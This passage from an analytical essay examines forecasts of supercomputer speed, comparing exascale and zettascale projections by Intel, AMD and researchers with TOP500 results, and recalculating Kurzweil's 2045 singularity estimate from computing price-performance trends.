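Kogge and Dally credited the 2008 study with foreseeing flat clock speeds, parallelism near a billion operations at a time, and trouble with memory. The study group missed the combination of CPUs with GPUs and was too pessimistic about cooling hot chips and about failures. It also worried that nobody could program such a machine. In 2009 most large programs ran fewer than 10,000 operations at once, according to OLCF's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). Frontier still needs about a billion, but much of that parallelism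 stays inside large nodes with several GPUs each. Frontier had about 9,400 nodes to connect, compared with about 224,000 in the study's strawman design.

Memory capacity and bandwidth grew more slowly than computing speed. If speed rose 1,000-fold while capacity per FLOPS fell more than 10-fold, total memory capacity grew less than 100-fold. By the same reasoning, total bandwidth, the rate at which processors can fetch data from memory, grew less than about 330-fold. Kothe (2023), in *Exascale Reflections*, observed that computing power had significantly outpaced the capacity and speed of memory. Kogge and Dally concluded that Frontier met the exascale goals for work dominated by arithmetic, but not for work dominated by memory or bandwidth.

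### One percent of the headline speed

The HPCG benchmark shows the effect of this lag. Both HPL and HPCG solve linear equations, but HPL's equations are dense, meaning every unknown appears in every equation. For n unknowns, HPL performs roughly (2/3)n^3 operations on n^2 coefficients, or about 2n/3 operations per coefficient. With a million unknowns, that is more than 600,000, so a processor can fetch a block of numbers once and work on it for a long time.

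HPCG's equations are sparse, meaning that almost all the coefficients are zero. Such equations arise in simulations where each point in space affects only its neighbours. A processor fetches a coefficient, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and then fetches the next. Kogge and Dally estimated that the test needs 8 to 10 bytes of memory traffic for every operation.

Frontier's 14.05 petaFLOPS on HPCG would require 110 to 140 petabytes of memory traffic a second. To run HPCG at its current HPL speed, Frontier would need 11 to 14 exabytes a second, about 100 times as much. Adding arithmetic units without faster memory would barely raise its HPCG score.

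Programs differ in how much of a supercomputer's peak speed they use. Kogge wrote in 2011 that realistic applications typically used 5 to 10 percent, while Frontier reaches 66 percent on HPL and less than one percent on HPCG. For a simulation that behaves like HPCG, a projection based on Frontier's HPL score is too high by a factor of 96 from the start, which is equivalent to 13 years of growth at a two-year doubling time.

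The gap between the best HPL and HPCG scores has also widened since 2020, because the HPCG score has grown much more slowly. To predict when such simulations will run 1,000 times faster, a forecaster therefore needs a different starting speed and a much longer doubling time.

### The break in 2013

The 2008 group doubted that the old TOP500 growth rates would last, and growth did slow. Kogge and Dally date the change in the curve of record-setting machines to 2013. The leading HPL score doubled about every 12 months from 1993 to 2007, but about every 19 months between the K computer's 10 petaFLOPS in 2011 and Frontier's debut.

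Growth in the sum of all 500 scores slowed at the same time. The Next Platform (2019), covering that June's list, reported totals of 0.749 exaFLOPS for June 2017 and 1.56 for June 2019, a doubling in just under two years. The total has kept to that pace, doubling about every 24 months from June 2017 to November 2026.

By June 2019 the slowdown had opened a wide gap between the list and the line that The Next Platform used for Moore's law:

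| Measure, June 2019 | Actual | On the Moore's law line | Actual as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine (Summit) | 149 petaFLOPS | nearly 500 petaFLOPS | about 30 percent |
| Sum of all 500 | 1.56 exaFLOPS | about 4 exaFLOPS | about 39 percent |
| Machine in 500th place | about 1 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | about 40 percent |

Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's authors, said in a talk reported by The Next Platform (2019) that growth at the bottom of the list slowed in June 2008, five years before growth in the total did. The recession that began in 2007, which some observers had blamed, cannot be the main cause, because growth stayed slow long after the economy recovered.

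Strohmaier attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, after which new chips offered more cores instead of faster clocks. Many machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which watch price closely. When new machines offered less extra speed for the money, companies bought smaller ones or put off buying, and performance growth at the bottom of the list slowed almost at once.

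Government laboratories, which own most of the largest machines, instead saved for an extra year or two and then bought bigger machines, which their fairly stable annual budgets allowed. These purchases kept the total growing at the old rate until 2013. By then, Strohmaier argued, the laboratories could not wait any longer between purchases. The Next Platform suggested that the switch to GPUs had also covered part of the shortfall. Such a switch helps only once, because GPU clock speeds have stopped rising too.

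The age of the machines fits this account. Between 2008 and 2013 the average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months to more than 15, and then levelled off. But older machines alone cannot explain a permanently slower rate. If a list's total speed doubles every year, making every machine seven or eight months older lowers the total by about a third, but the total grows as fast as before once the age stops rising. The lasting slowdown must come from what a year's budget buys. If spending is flat, the speed of new machines can grow only as fast as price-performance, the speed each dollar buys. The Next Platform noted that making a supercomputer more powerful was far easier than reducing the cost of a unit of computing.

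A forecaster in 2012 would have had almost 20 years of TOP500 data that fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The physical cause of the slowdown was already several years old, but it did not yet show in the list's total performance because the largest buyers were saving up to compensate.

### Three trend lines, three dates

How late Frontier was depends on which trend line is used. The Next Platform's Moore's-law line put the first exaFLOPS machine in September 2020, and Kogge and Dally's extrapolation put it in about 2018. The 2008 group had arrived at 2020.

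Each line has a starting date and a slope. The Next Platform's passes through nearly 500 petaFLOPS in June 2019 and 1,000 in September 2020, so its doubling time is about 15 months. Ten doublings back from there, it passes through one petaFLOPS in about 2008. Kogge and Dally's line covers the same factor of 1,000 in the ten years after Roadrunner, which gives a doubling time of about 12 months:

| Trend line | One petaFLOPS | Doubling time | One exaFLOPS |
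|---|---|---|---|
| Kogge's group, 2008 | 2010 | 12 to 13 months | 2020 |
| The Next Platform, 2019 | about 2008 | about 15 months | September 2020 |
| Kogge and Dally, 2022 | 2008 | about 12 months | about 2018 |
| Actual machines | June 2008 | about 17 months | June 2022 |

The 2008 group assumed faster growth than The Next Platform but a later start, so the two reached almost the same date. If the group had known that Roadrunner would reach a petaFLOPS in 2008, its growth rate would have given a date of 2018 or 2019. Its actual forecast was more accurate because the error in its starting date partly offset the error in its growth rate.

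The term "Moore's law" does not determine which doubling time to use either, since 15 months is shorter than the 18 or 24 months people usually quote. Extrapolating from Roadrunner with a 24-month doubling time would have put the first exascale machine in 2028, six years after Frontier.

### A ceiling at 0.35 exaFLOPS

Other forecasts were too pessimistic. The computer scientist János Végh argued that conventional supercomputers were close to a limit, and he used his model of parallel computing to predict that their speed would level off near 0.35 exaFLOPS. Fugaku exceeded that figure in 2020, reaching 0.442 exaFLOPS. Frontier's first score was three times the predicted limit, and LineShine's is six times the limit.

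Végh's starting point was Amdahl's law, a standard result about dividing up work. Suppose that a share s of a job has to run on one processor while the others wait. If each of N processors has speed p, their combined speed is

R = pN / (1 + s(N − 1))

As N grows, R approaches p/s but never exceeds it. If s is one part in a million, even an unlimited number of processors is only a million times as fast as one. Végh included in s the program's own sequential steps, the time a machine needs to hand out work to its processors and collect the results, and the time signals take to cross the machine. Some of these delays grow with the number of processors, so in his model adding more processors eventually stops helping.

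The law itself is sound for a job of fixed size, but the ceiling holds only if p and s stay the same. A rough estimate of the ceiling needs only a machine's peak speed P and its HPL score R. For large N the formula becomes R = P/(1 + sN), which rearranges to

p/s = P / (P/R − 1)

Summit's peak of 0.201 exaFLOPS and score of 0.149 give a ceiling of about 0.57 exaFLOPS, near Végh's figure. Frontier's first results give 3.2 exaFLOPS, and LineShine's give about 11. The estimated ceiling rose about 20-fold from Summit to LineShine, faster than the scores did.

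The ceiling rose partly because p increased. A Frontier node with four GPUs does far more arithmetic than an older node before it has to exchange data with its neighbours, so fewer units need coordination for the same total speed. The sequential share s can also shrink as the problem grows, and operators run larger problems on machines with more memory. HPL's arithmetic grows as n^3 and its data as n^2, so doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, which roughly halves the share of time spent moving data.

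Sparse problems like HPCG's do not allow this, because their arithmetic grows only in proportion to their data. The best HPCG score in 2026, 0.022 exaFLOPS, is still far below the limit Végh predicted.

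## Intel's and AMD's dates for a zettaFLOPS machine

In October 2021, before Frontier was on the TOP500, Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, announced an aim of reaching one zettaFLOPS (1,000 exaFLOPS) by 2027. AMD, which made Frontier's processors, extrapolated from past trends in 2023 and projected a date of about 2035. Starting from Frontier's debut, the top speed would have to double about every seven months to meet Intel's date and about every 16 months to meet AMD's. In November 2026, Xinhua reported a top score of 2.198 exaFLOPS, 0.22 percent of a zettaFLOPS.

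### Intel's aim for 2027

Gelsinger told The Next Platform that "zettascale in 2027 is a huge internal initiative" and described it as a 1,000-fold gain in five years. That is ten doublings in 60 months, or one every six months, which is faster than the nine-month doubling behind DARPA's 2015 goal. The Next Platform estimated that a zettaFLOPS machine using the hardware of Aurora, which Intel was then building, would need 22.2 million GPUs and 24.7 gigawatts. If computing density doubled every year for five years with no increase in power per node, the machine would still need 772 megawatts.

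A month later Raja Koduri, who led Intel's accelerated computing group, sketched the plan on a notepad in a bar. According to ServeTheHome's *Raja’s Chip Notes Lay Out Intel’s Path to Zettascale*, he started from Aurora's planned 2 exaFLOPS and multiplied it by expected gains of 16 from chip architecture, 2 from lower voltages and better cooling, 3 from cheaper data movement and 5 from finer manufacturing. Together these make a 480-fold gain, or 960 exaFLOPS, in a power budget of about 50 megawatts. Koduri acknowledged that some of the technology needed did not exist yet.

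The date in the notes was 2027 to 2028. ServeTheHome's reporter recalled perhaps suggesting the extra year to allow more margin. Sieslack's *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale* quoted Intel's Jeff McVeigh giving the same range in 2022.

Multiplying the four gains assumes that they are independent. Cutress (2022), in *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri*, objected that several overlap. For example, a finer manufacturing process may allow a lower voltage, so multiplying both gains would count part of the same saving twice. Koduri replied that improvements within a node might give a factor of 10, or 20 to 30 with every technology combined. At least another factor of 16 therefore had to come from changes to the system as a whole, which he did not detail. He confirmed that Intel meant a single machine and 64-bit arithmetic. Cutress also noted that the TOP500's trend pointed to only about 10 exaFLOPS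 in 2027.

Intel then changed its date again. Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023) described its latest claim, in *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, as a zettaFLOPS by the end of the decade, and calculated that the annual doubling Intel promised would reach a zettaFLOPS in 2032.

The first two steps of the plan fell short. Aurora has a peak of 1.98 exaFLOPS, close to the planned figure, but scores 1.012 exaFLOPS on HPL, where The Next Platform had expected about 1.7. Multiplying that score by the full factor of 480 would give only 486 exaFLOPS, less than half a zettaFLOPS. The second step was Falcon Shores, planned for 2024 or 2025, which would combine CPU and GPU designs in one package. Intel decided in January 2025 to use it only as an internal test chip (Fortune, *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*, 2025), two months after Gelsinger left.

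A research programme continued after the product ended. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC and INTEL announce a joint laboratory* promised up to €400 million over ten years for work on zettascale machines. The resulting Barcelona Zettascale Lab now has a working test chip made with Intel's manufacturing process, according to HotHardware's *RISC-V Silicon Successfully Fabricated on Intel 3 In Major Chip Milestone*. The chip is part of a European effort to develop its own processors, and is still a long way from a supercomputer.

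### AMD's extrapolation to 2035

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, presented the company's projection at a chip design conference in 2023, with an accompanying paper, *Innovation For the Next Decade of Compute Efficiency* (Su and Naffziger, 2023). According to The Next Platform, Su found that supercomputer speed had doubled every 1.2 years and speed per watt every 2.2 years. If both trends continued, a zettaFLOPS machine would arrive around 2035, deliver 2,140 gigaFLOPS per watt and draw about 500 megawatts.

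Su did not expect anyone to build that machine. "It's not practical for us to do that," she said, comparing its power demand with the output of a nuclear power plant. She argued that efficiency had to become the industry's first priority.

The power figure follows from a division:

power = speed / efficiency

Speed is in FLOPS and efficiency in FLOPS per watt, so the result is in watts. If speed doubles every a years and efficiency every b years, power after t years is

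P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/a) / 2^(t/b) = P₀ × 2^(t × (1/a − 1/b))

Power therefore also grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ab/(b − a). For a = 1.2 and b = 2.2, that is 2.64 years. Starting from Frontier's first score, efficiency and power reproduces AMD's result closely, and the same two trends can run on past it:

| Speed | Date | Efficiency (gigaFLOPS per watt) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.102 exaFLOPS | mid-2022 | 52 | 21 megawatts |
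| 1 zettaFLOPS | 2034 | about 2,150 | 465 megawatts |
| 1 yottaFLOPS | 2046 | about 93,000 | 10.7 gigawatts |
| 1,000 yottaFLOPS | 2058 | about 4 million | 250 gigawatts |

Each thousandfold gain in speed multiplies the power needed by 23, even though efficiency keeps improving at its old rate. Klotz, in *AMD says zettascale supercomputers will need half a gigawatt to operate*, equates half a gigawatt with the power used by 375,000 homes. By that measure, the 2046 machine would use as much electricity as eight million homes, and the 2058 machine as much as 187 million.

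Both doubling times can hold only while someone is willing to supply the extra power. Once power stops rising, speed can grow only as fast as efficiency. If power were capped at 60 megawatts and efficiency kept doubling every 2.2 years, the first zettaFLOPS machine would arrive in about 2041 instead of 2034.

Cost sets a similar limit. The Next Platform calculated in 2022 that Oak Ridge's price per petaFLOPS of peak speed had fallen 16-fold in ten years, to $400,000. If the price fell 16-fold again by 2032, a zettaFLOPS machine would still cost $25 billion, about 40 times as much as Frontier.

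### Voltage and wires

A chip uses much of its energy charging and discharging its wires and transistors. Each switching event takes energy proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuit holds at a given voltage. A longer wire has more capacitance.

Dennard scaling reduced both capacitance and voltage by the shrinking factor κ, so the energy of a switch fell by a factor of κ³. With κ = 1.4, each generation of chips used 2.7 times less energy per switch than the one before. If the voltage stays the same, the energy falls only by a factor of 1.4, and by less if the wires do not get shorter.

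Voltages had stopped falling, and Kogge and Dally found that wires now limited how closely circuits could fit together. They expected the smallest features of a transistor to shrink by another factor of three or more, but they expected little improvement in metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next. Smaller transistors would then be connected by wires almost as long as before. Stacking layers of circuits might increase density eightfold, but they thought it would be costly and save little energy.

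Su was more hopeful about stacking, because it can put memory directly on top of a processor and shorten the path data must travel. AMD and Samsung had also found that running some routines inside memory chips could cut the energy of memory access by up to 85 percent. Both techniques save energy on data movement, but Kogge and Dally put 64-bit arithmetic alone at about 10 picojoules per operation, roughly half of the 19 picojoules that Frontier used in total. Eliminating all energy use other than arithmetic would therefore only about double Frontier's efficiency.

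### Estimates in gigawatts

Kogge and Dally expected the energy of a 64-bit operation to fall from 10 picojoules to 2 or 3. The arithmetic circuits of a zettaFLOPS machine would then draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, not counting memory or the network. They concluded that a zettaFLOPS on HPL was not feasible with a reasonable amount of energy. AMD's figure of 2,140 gigaFLOPS per watt allows only 0.47 picojoules per operation for the entire machine, less than a quarter of what they expected the arithmetic to need.

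Matsuoka and colleagues reached a similar figure from Frontier's peak speed. They calculated that a zettaFLOPS machine limited to 100 megawatts would have to be 125 times as efficient as Frontier. They took a factor of 5 by 2034 from an industry chip roadmap, rounding up from 4.27. The remaining factor of 25 would have to come from more transistors per chip and more nodes, which would raise the machine's power draw to 2.5 gigawatts. They judged that building it would depend mainly on the will to pay for it, although slow memory and networks might limit performance even on HPL. Starting from Frontier's HPL score instead of its peak raises the estimate to 3.8 gigawatts.

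The forecasts differ mainly in how much efficiency they assume. Frontier's debut score and power provide a common baseline:

| Assumption | Gain in efficiency over Frontier's debut | Power for one zettaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 | 19 gigawatts |
| Chip roadmap to 2034, rounded up | 5 | 3.8 gigawatts |
| Koduri's upper estimate within a node | 30 | 640 megawatts |
| AMD's trend | 41 | 467 megawatts |
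| Matsuoka and colleagues' date of 2037 | 96 | 200 megawatts |
| AMD's target for 2035 | 192 | 100 megawatts |
| Intel's plan | 383 | 50 megawatts |

To avoid the half-gigawatt machine in its own projection, AMD would need to meet the target reported in Appuals' *AMD Aims to Break the ZettaFLOP Barrier by 2035*. That target requires efficiency to double about every 20 months instead of every 26.

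Despite their estimate of 2.5 gigawatts, Matsuoka and colleagues offered a "more realistic, yet optimistic" timeline with three separate dates:

- 2032 for a machine with a theoretical peak of 10^21 operations a second at any precision, drawing 50 megawatts.
- 2037 for a machine that scores one zettaFLOPS on HPL in 64-bit arithmetic, drawing 200 megawatts.
- 2038 for a scientific application that sustains one zettaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic.

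The 2037 date requires efficiency to double every 2.2 years from Frontier's level, the same rate as in AMD's projection, so it depends on the old trend continuing. The chip roadmap accounts for only a small part of the gain. The one-year gap between the benchmark and a working application also looks short. It might be enough for a program dominated by arithmetic, but a simulation that behaves like HPCG would have to run at 45,000 times the best HPCG score of 2026.

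### The dates in late 2026

Counting to the end of each named year, the projections imply these doubling times for the top HPL score:

| Projection | Date | Doubling time from Frontier's debut | Doubling time needed from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, October 2021 | 2027 | 7 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Intel, later range | 2028 | 8 months | 3 months |
| Intel, end of the decade | 2030 | 10 months | 6 months |
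| AMD | 2035 | 16 months | 12 months |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | 2037 | 19 months | 15 months |

The top score took 48 months to double after Frontier's debut, from June 2022 to June 2026. It did not rise in November 2026, so the average doubling time over the whole period is about 54 months. No plausible machine could meet Intel's original date. Even the 10 exaFLOPS that Cutress offered as a sober alternative for 2027 would require the top score to rise 4.5-fold in about a year.

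AMD's date is still nine years away, but its two trends have already failed to hold. Extended from Frontier's debut, they give about 15 exaFLOPS, 215 gigaFLOPS per watt and 69 megawatts in November 2026. LineShine has about a seventh of that speed, a quarter of that efficiency and 61 percent of that power. Most of the shortfall in speed therefore comes from efficiency, which Su had singled out.

The speed trend was probably too steep from the start because it covered more than two decades, including the years before growth slowed in 2013. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, the top score doubled only about every 17 months. Klotz reports that AMD showed the same projection again at a conference in 2025. By then, the top score was less than a third of the trend value.

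In mid-2022 the US Department of Energy, which buys such machines, asked vendors how they might build systems of 10 to 20 exaFLOPS from 2025 and more than 100 exaFLOPS from 2030, within 20 to 60 megawatts. It based these rough targets on trends over the previous 20 years, and expected systems in 2026 to be about eight times as fast as those in 2022. El Capitan, its fastest machine in 2026, scores 1.6 times what Frontier first scored in 2022.

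### Changing the unit

The Department of Energy specified 64-bit arithmetic for those targets and asked for 16-bit figures separately, expecting them to be 8 to 16 times as high. A company that doesn't state the precision can therefore advertise a figure that would take years of hardware progress to reach in 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan's mixed-precision score is 9.2 times its HPL score, according to TOP500. A gain of that size would take about 14 years at the pace of the HPL record since 2022.

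In the mixed-precision test, a machine solves a system of linear equations approximately using numbers shorter than 64 bits, then corrects the answer repeatedly until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The score is an effective rate, so a machine that gets the answer three times as fast as it would in pure 64-bit arithmetic scores three times the FLOPS. Better software can raise the score without new hardware. Summit scored 148.6 petaFLOPS on HPL in 2019 and 450 on the mixed-precision test. By June 2022, better solvers had raised its mixed-precision score to 1.41 exaFLOPS, above Frontier's first HPL score.

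The time saved is real, but The Next Platform argued that such scores should not count toward a 20-exaFLOPS target because programs differ in how much they benefit. Matsuoka and colleagues estimated that 16-bit units offer an eightfold advantage over 64-bit ones and that 3-bit numbers might add another factor of five. With both gains, a machine with a 64-bit peak of only 25 exaFLOPS could be rated at 10^21 operations a second.

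Changes in numerical precision also complicate claims about chips. Su said AMD's MI300 generation could improve efficiency or performance by five to eight times, partly through new number formats. El Capitan, which uses those chips, is only 17 percent more efficient at 64-bit precision than Frontier was at its debut. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a 1,000-fold gain in single-GPU performance over a decade. Dally attributed only a factor of 2.5 to finer manufacturing. Another factor of two came from sparsity, a way of simplifying the numbers inside an AI model.

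Some recently announced systems already exceed a zettaFLOPS by such measures. In September 2024 the cloud company Oracle introduced a cluster of 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with a stated speed of 2.4 zettaFLOPS. Klotz doesn't give the precision for that figure, but the cluster's likely power draw rules out 64-bit arithmetic. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is rated at 1,000 watts, so 131,072 of them would draw about 131 megawatts. The cluster would then deliver about 18,000 gigaFLOPS per watt, 250 times as much as the most efficient machine on the June 2026 TOP500. The stated speed works out to about 18 petaFLOPS per GPU, which is close to Nvidia's advertised peak for 4-bit arithmetic.

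Oracle followed in 2025 with Zettascale10, a cluster of 800,000 GPUs. TechTarget's *Oracle's Sudha Raghavan on AI's infrastructure renaissance* compares its 16 zettaFLOPS with Frontier's 1.1 exaFLOPS, which makes it look more than 14,000 times as fast. Oracle's figure is exactly 20 petaFLOPS per GPU, which suggests that the company multiplied a chip's rated peak by the number of chips. Frontier's figure is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic, so the ratio does not measure progress in either rated peak or measured 64-bit speed.

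AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* goes further and discusses what 10 yottaFLOPS could power. Reaching that figure would take more than 4,000 clusters like Oracle's first one, and the GPUs alone would draw about 550 gigawatts. AMD is writing about AI demand across many industries, and the figure makes sense only as a total for a very large number of machines.

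## Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the choice of curve

Dating the singularity from a trend in computing requires picking the amount of computing at which society should change. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, picked one and arrived at 2045. He compared the combined power of all human brains with all the computing power that people buy in a year, rather than with the fastest single machine.

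### From $1,000 of computing to 2045

Kurzweil measures progress by price-performance, here the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing by 2030, enough for 10^9 purchases of $1,000.
3. One year's new hardware will therefore perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
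4. A human brain performs about 10^16, so 10^10 people together also perform about 10^26.
5. This equality will not yet be the singularity, because it will not greatly expand human intelligence.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new hardware will then perform 10^35, a billion times as many as all human brains, and Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045.

One equation covers all six steps:

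c × S/1,000 = M × N × B

Here c is the computing power that $1,000 buys, S is yearly spending in dollars, N is the number of people and B is the computing power of one brain. M is the required ratio of the computing power of a year's new hardware to that of all human brains combined. The equation gives c = 10^17 for M = 1 and c = 10^26 for M = 10^9.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
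| Yearly spending in 2005 | more than $10^11 | estimate of actual spending |
| Yearly spending from 2030, S | $10^12 | forecast |
| Computing per $1,000, c | 10^17, later 10^26 | extrapolation |
| Number of people, N | 10^10 | round number |
| Power of one brain, B | 10^16 | estimate, with 10^19 as an alternative |
| Multiple of all brains, M | 10^9 | Kurzweil's choice |

Only the 2005 spending figure describes something that had already happened. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds no clear reason why a billionfold excess would transform society when equality would not. AI Impacts suggests that the billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. It also notes that the calculation compares all living brains with one year's production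 of hardware, when the total hardware in use would be a better comparison. The difference is small if computers last only a few years.

The book's price-performance figures do not lie on a single smooth curve. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. To get from there to 10^17 in the early 2030s, price-performance would have to double only once every three and a half years, but to get from 10^17 to 10^26 by 2045, it would have to double about every five months. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he expected $1,000 of computing to match about 1,000 brains by 2030, which is 10^19 calculations per second, or 100 times the figure of 10^17. Even from 10^19, price-performance would have to double about every eight months to reach 10^26 by 2045.

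### What a brain computes

Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations a second is for a machine that reproduces what the brain does without copying how each cell does it. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron would take 10^19, a thousand times as much. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil gives 2 × 10^16, which works out to 200 calculations a second for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second, and a rate of 10 a second would lower the estimate to 10^15.

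Estimates of memory vary even more. Kurzweil assumes that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of a subject, such as board positions in chess, and that these are one percent of what the expert knows. At a million bits per chunk, a brain would hold 10^13 bits. Counting 10,000 bits for each connection gives 10^18 bits, or 100,000 times as many.

Frontier's first score of 1.102 exaFLOPS equals about 110 brains by the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, and about a ninth of a brain by the higher one. Frontier cost about $600 million, so even by the lower estimate, one brain's worth of computing power cost over $5 million. Consumer chips that use lower-precision numbers are much cheaper per calculation.

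Machine intelligence also requires software. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expected that software about a decade after the hardware, mainly from studying the brain, because the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year. AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil never measures software progress on the same time scale as hardware progress in the book, so he gives no reason to expect both on schedule.

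The equation for 2045 has no term for software. Better algorithms could bring the same abilities with less hardware, and missing software could delay them whatever the hardware costs. Kurzweil's separate forecast of human-level AI by 2029 therefore does not depend on the billionfold threshold and could be right even if the 2045 calculation is wrong.

### The update in 2024

Kurzweil (2024) kept the date of 2045 in *The Singularity is Nearer*. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and Kurzweil put the doubling time at about 16 months. The two figures agree, since an 11,200-fold increase is about 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months over 18 years.

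In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the book, Kurzweil reported half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, 75 quadrillion times the figure for 1939. That is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. In a Science Friday interview, he gave 135 billion per dollar but the same 75-quadrillionfold increase, which fits only the half-trillion figure.

Half a trillion calculations per second per dollar is 5 × 10^14 per $1,000, a twentieth of what the 2005 book forecast for around 2020. If price-performance keeps doubling every 16 months from mid-2024, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2030 and 10^17 in late 2034, only slightly later than the forecast date of the early 2030s. But it would not buy 10^26 until 2074. To get there by 2045, price-performance would have to double every 6.6 months, about two and a half times as fast as Kurzweil says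 it does.

A change in the brain estimate B has the same effect as an equal change in the multiple M, because the equation multiplies them. The table shows how the date moves if either one changes by a factor of 1,000, with yearly spending fixed at $10^12:

| Doubling time from mid-2024 | Requirement 1,000 times lower | Kurzweil's requirement | Requirement 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 months | 2039 | 2045 | 2050 |
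| 12 months | 2052 | 2062 | 2072 |
| 16 months | 2061 | 2074 | 2087 |
| 24 months | 2079 | 2099 | 2119 |

A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, so it shifts the date more when growth is slower. Replacing 10^16 with Kurzweil's higher brain estimate of 10^19 makes the date about five years later in the first row and 20 years later in the last. Setting the threshold at equality with human brains instead of a billion times their capacity would remove 30 doublings, or 40 years at the 16-month pace. Raising spending tenfold, to $10 trillion a year, would bring the date forward by only 4.4 years at that pace.

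Kurzweil also changed his description of the singularity between the two books. In 2005 he described it as the year in which people would build a billion times the computing power of all human brains. In 2024 he described it as the point at which people who have merged with AI expand their intelligence a millionfold. If all 10^10 people did so, they would need 10^32 calculations per second, a thousandth of the 2005 requirement. He kept the date of 2045 even though the requirement had apparently fallen by ten doublings.

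Kurzweil now says that the singularity is a metaphor and that exponential growth never becomes infinite. His 2024 book still places the early 2020s in "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", although an exponential curve has no distinct steepening part.

### Three curves through the same past

On the logarithmic chart in the 2024 book, price-performance forms a roughly straight line, but the date of 2045 requires the line to bend upward. One super-exponential formula that does so is

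log₂ C(t) = a + b × 2^(t/D)

where C is price-performance, t is time, and a, b and D are constants. The doubling time halves every D years. Growth becomes enormous under this formula, but C is still finite at every date.

Recent hardware and the record since 1900 support different forecasts. In the few years before 2023, measured doubling times were between two and three years. On an exponential curve at about that pace, computing becomes roughly 10 times cheaper by 2030. A super-exponential curve through Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century, extended to 2023, has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and on that curve computing becomes roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030. The argument for the second curve is that each generation of technology speeds up, matures and slows down, so measurements from a single generation miss the jump to the next.

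The figure of 1,000 is very approximate, however. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would multiply price-performance by only about 185 in seven years. To reach 1,000, price-performance would have to double about every eight months on average, so the doubling time would have to shrink quickly within the decade.

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, bends the line the other way. Zhang observed that the doubling time of transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, had grown from one year in Moore's first forecast to two years in the second and more than three by 2022. Zhang's replacement, which the paper calls "Nick's law", is

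y = a × x/ln x + b

where y is the logarithm of density or performance and x is the year minus 1943. Because ln x keeps increasing, the curve rises more and more slowly, but it never stops rising. Zhang found that it also fitted the combined performance of the TOP500 better than a straight line did, and cautiously bet that it would hold for another 20 years.

The formula produces a much smaller slowdown than the one Zhang describes, in which the doubling time rises from one year to more than three. Its slope is proportional to (ln x − 1)/(ln x)². Between 1965 and 2022 that slope falls by about a fifth, which lengthens the doubling time by only 24 percent. Zhang treats x/ln x as an approximation to the logarithmic integral, and using that integral directly lengthens the doubling time by 41 percent.

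| Curve | Doubling time at the start | Later doubling times | Gain in seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | about 25 months | constant | about 10-fold |
| Super-exponential | about 11 months in 2023 | shorter | about 1,000-fold |
| Zhang's figure for transistor density | more than 36 months in 2022 | longer | less than 5-fold |

The last row is about density, which is only one contributor to price-performance, so all three trends could in principle hold for a time. Even if transistors shrink slowly, chips can become cheaper per calculation through larger production runs, new designs or number formats that use fewer bits.

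A few years of new prices do not easily settle which curve is right, because performance per dollar depends so much on which operations are counted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, performs about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, or 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000. Counting 8-bit operations on its specialised circuits raises that to 4.1 × 10^14. Including the multiplications these circuits can skip when many of the numbers are zero doubles it to 8.3 × 10^14. These figures for the same card at the same price differ by a factor of 16, and Kurzweil's 5 × 10^14 for 2024 falls within their range.

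Between mid-2023 and the end of 2026, the exponential curve predicts a gain of about 3-fold. The super-exponential curve predicts a gain from 14-fold, if the doubling time stays at 0.93 years, to about 32-fold, if it already averages eight months. The two curves' predictions differ by a factor of 4 to 10, which is less than the range for that single card.

### How forecast errors grow

Even a forecaster who is sure that growth is exponential needs to know how far off the result may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this with the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. The usual method draws a straight line through the logarithm of the cost and treats every deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

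y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from the actual cost of the year before, so shocks have permanent effects. For example, if a factory fire keeps prices high for a year, the model's forecast for later years falls from that higher level instead of returning to the earlier trend line.

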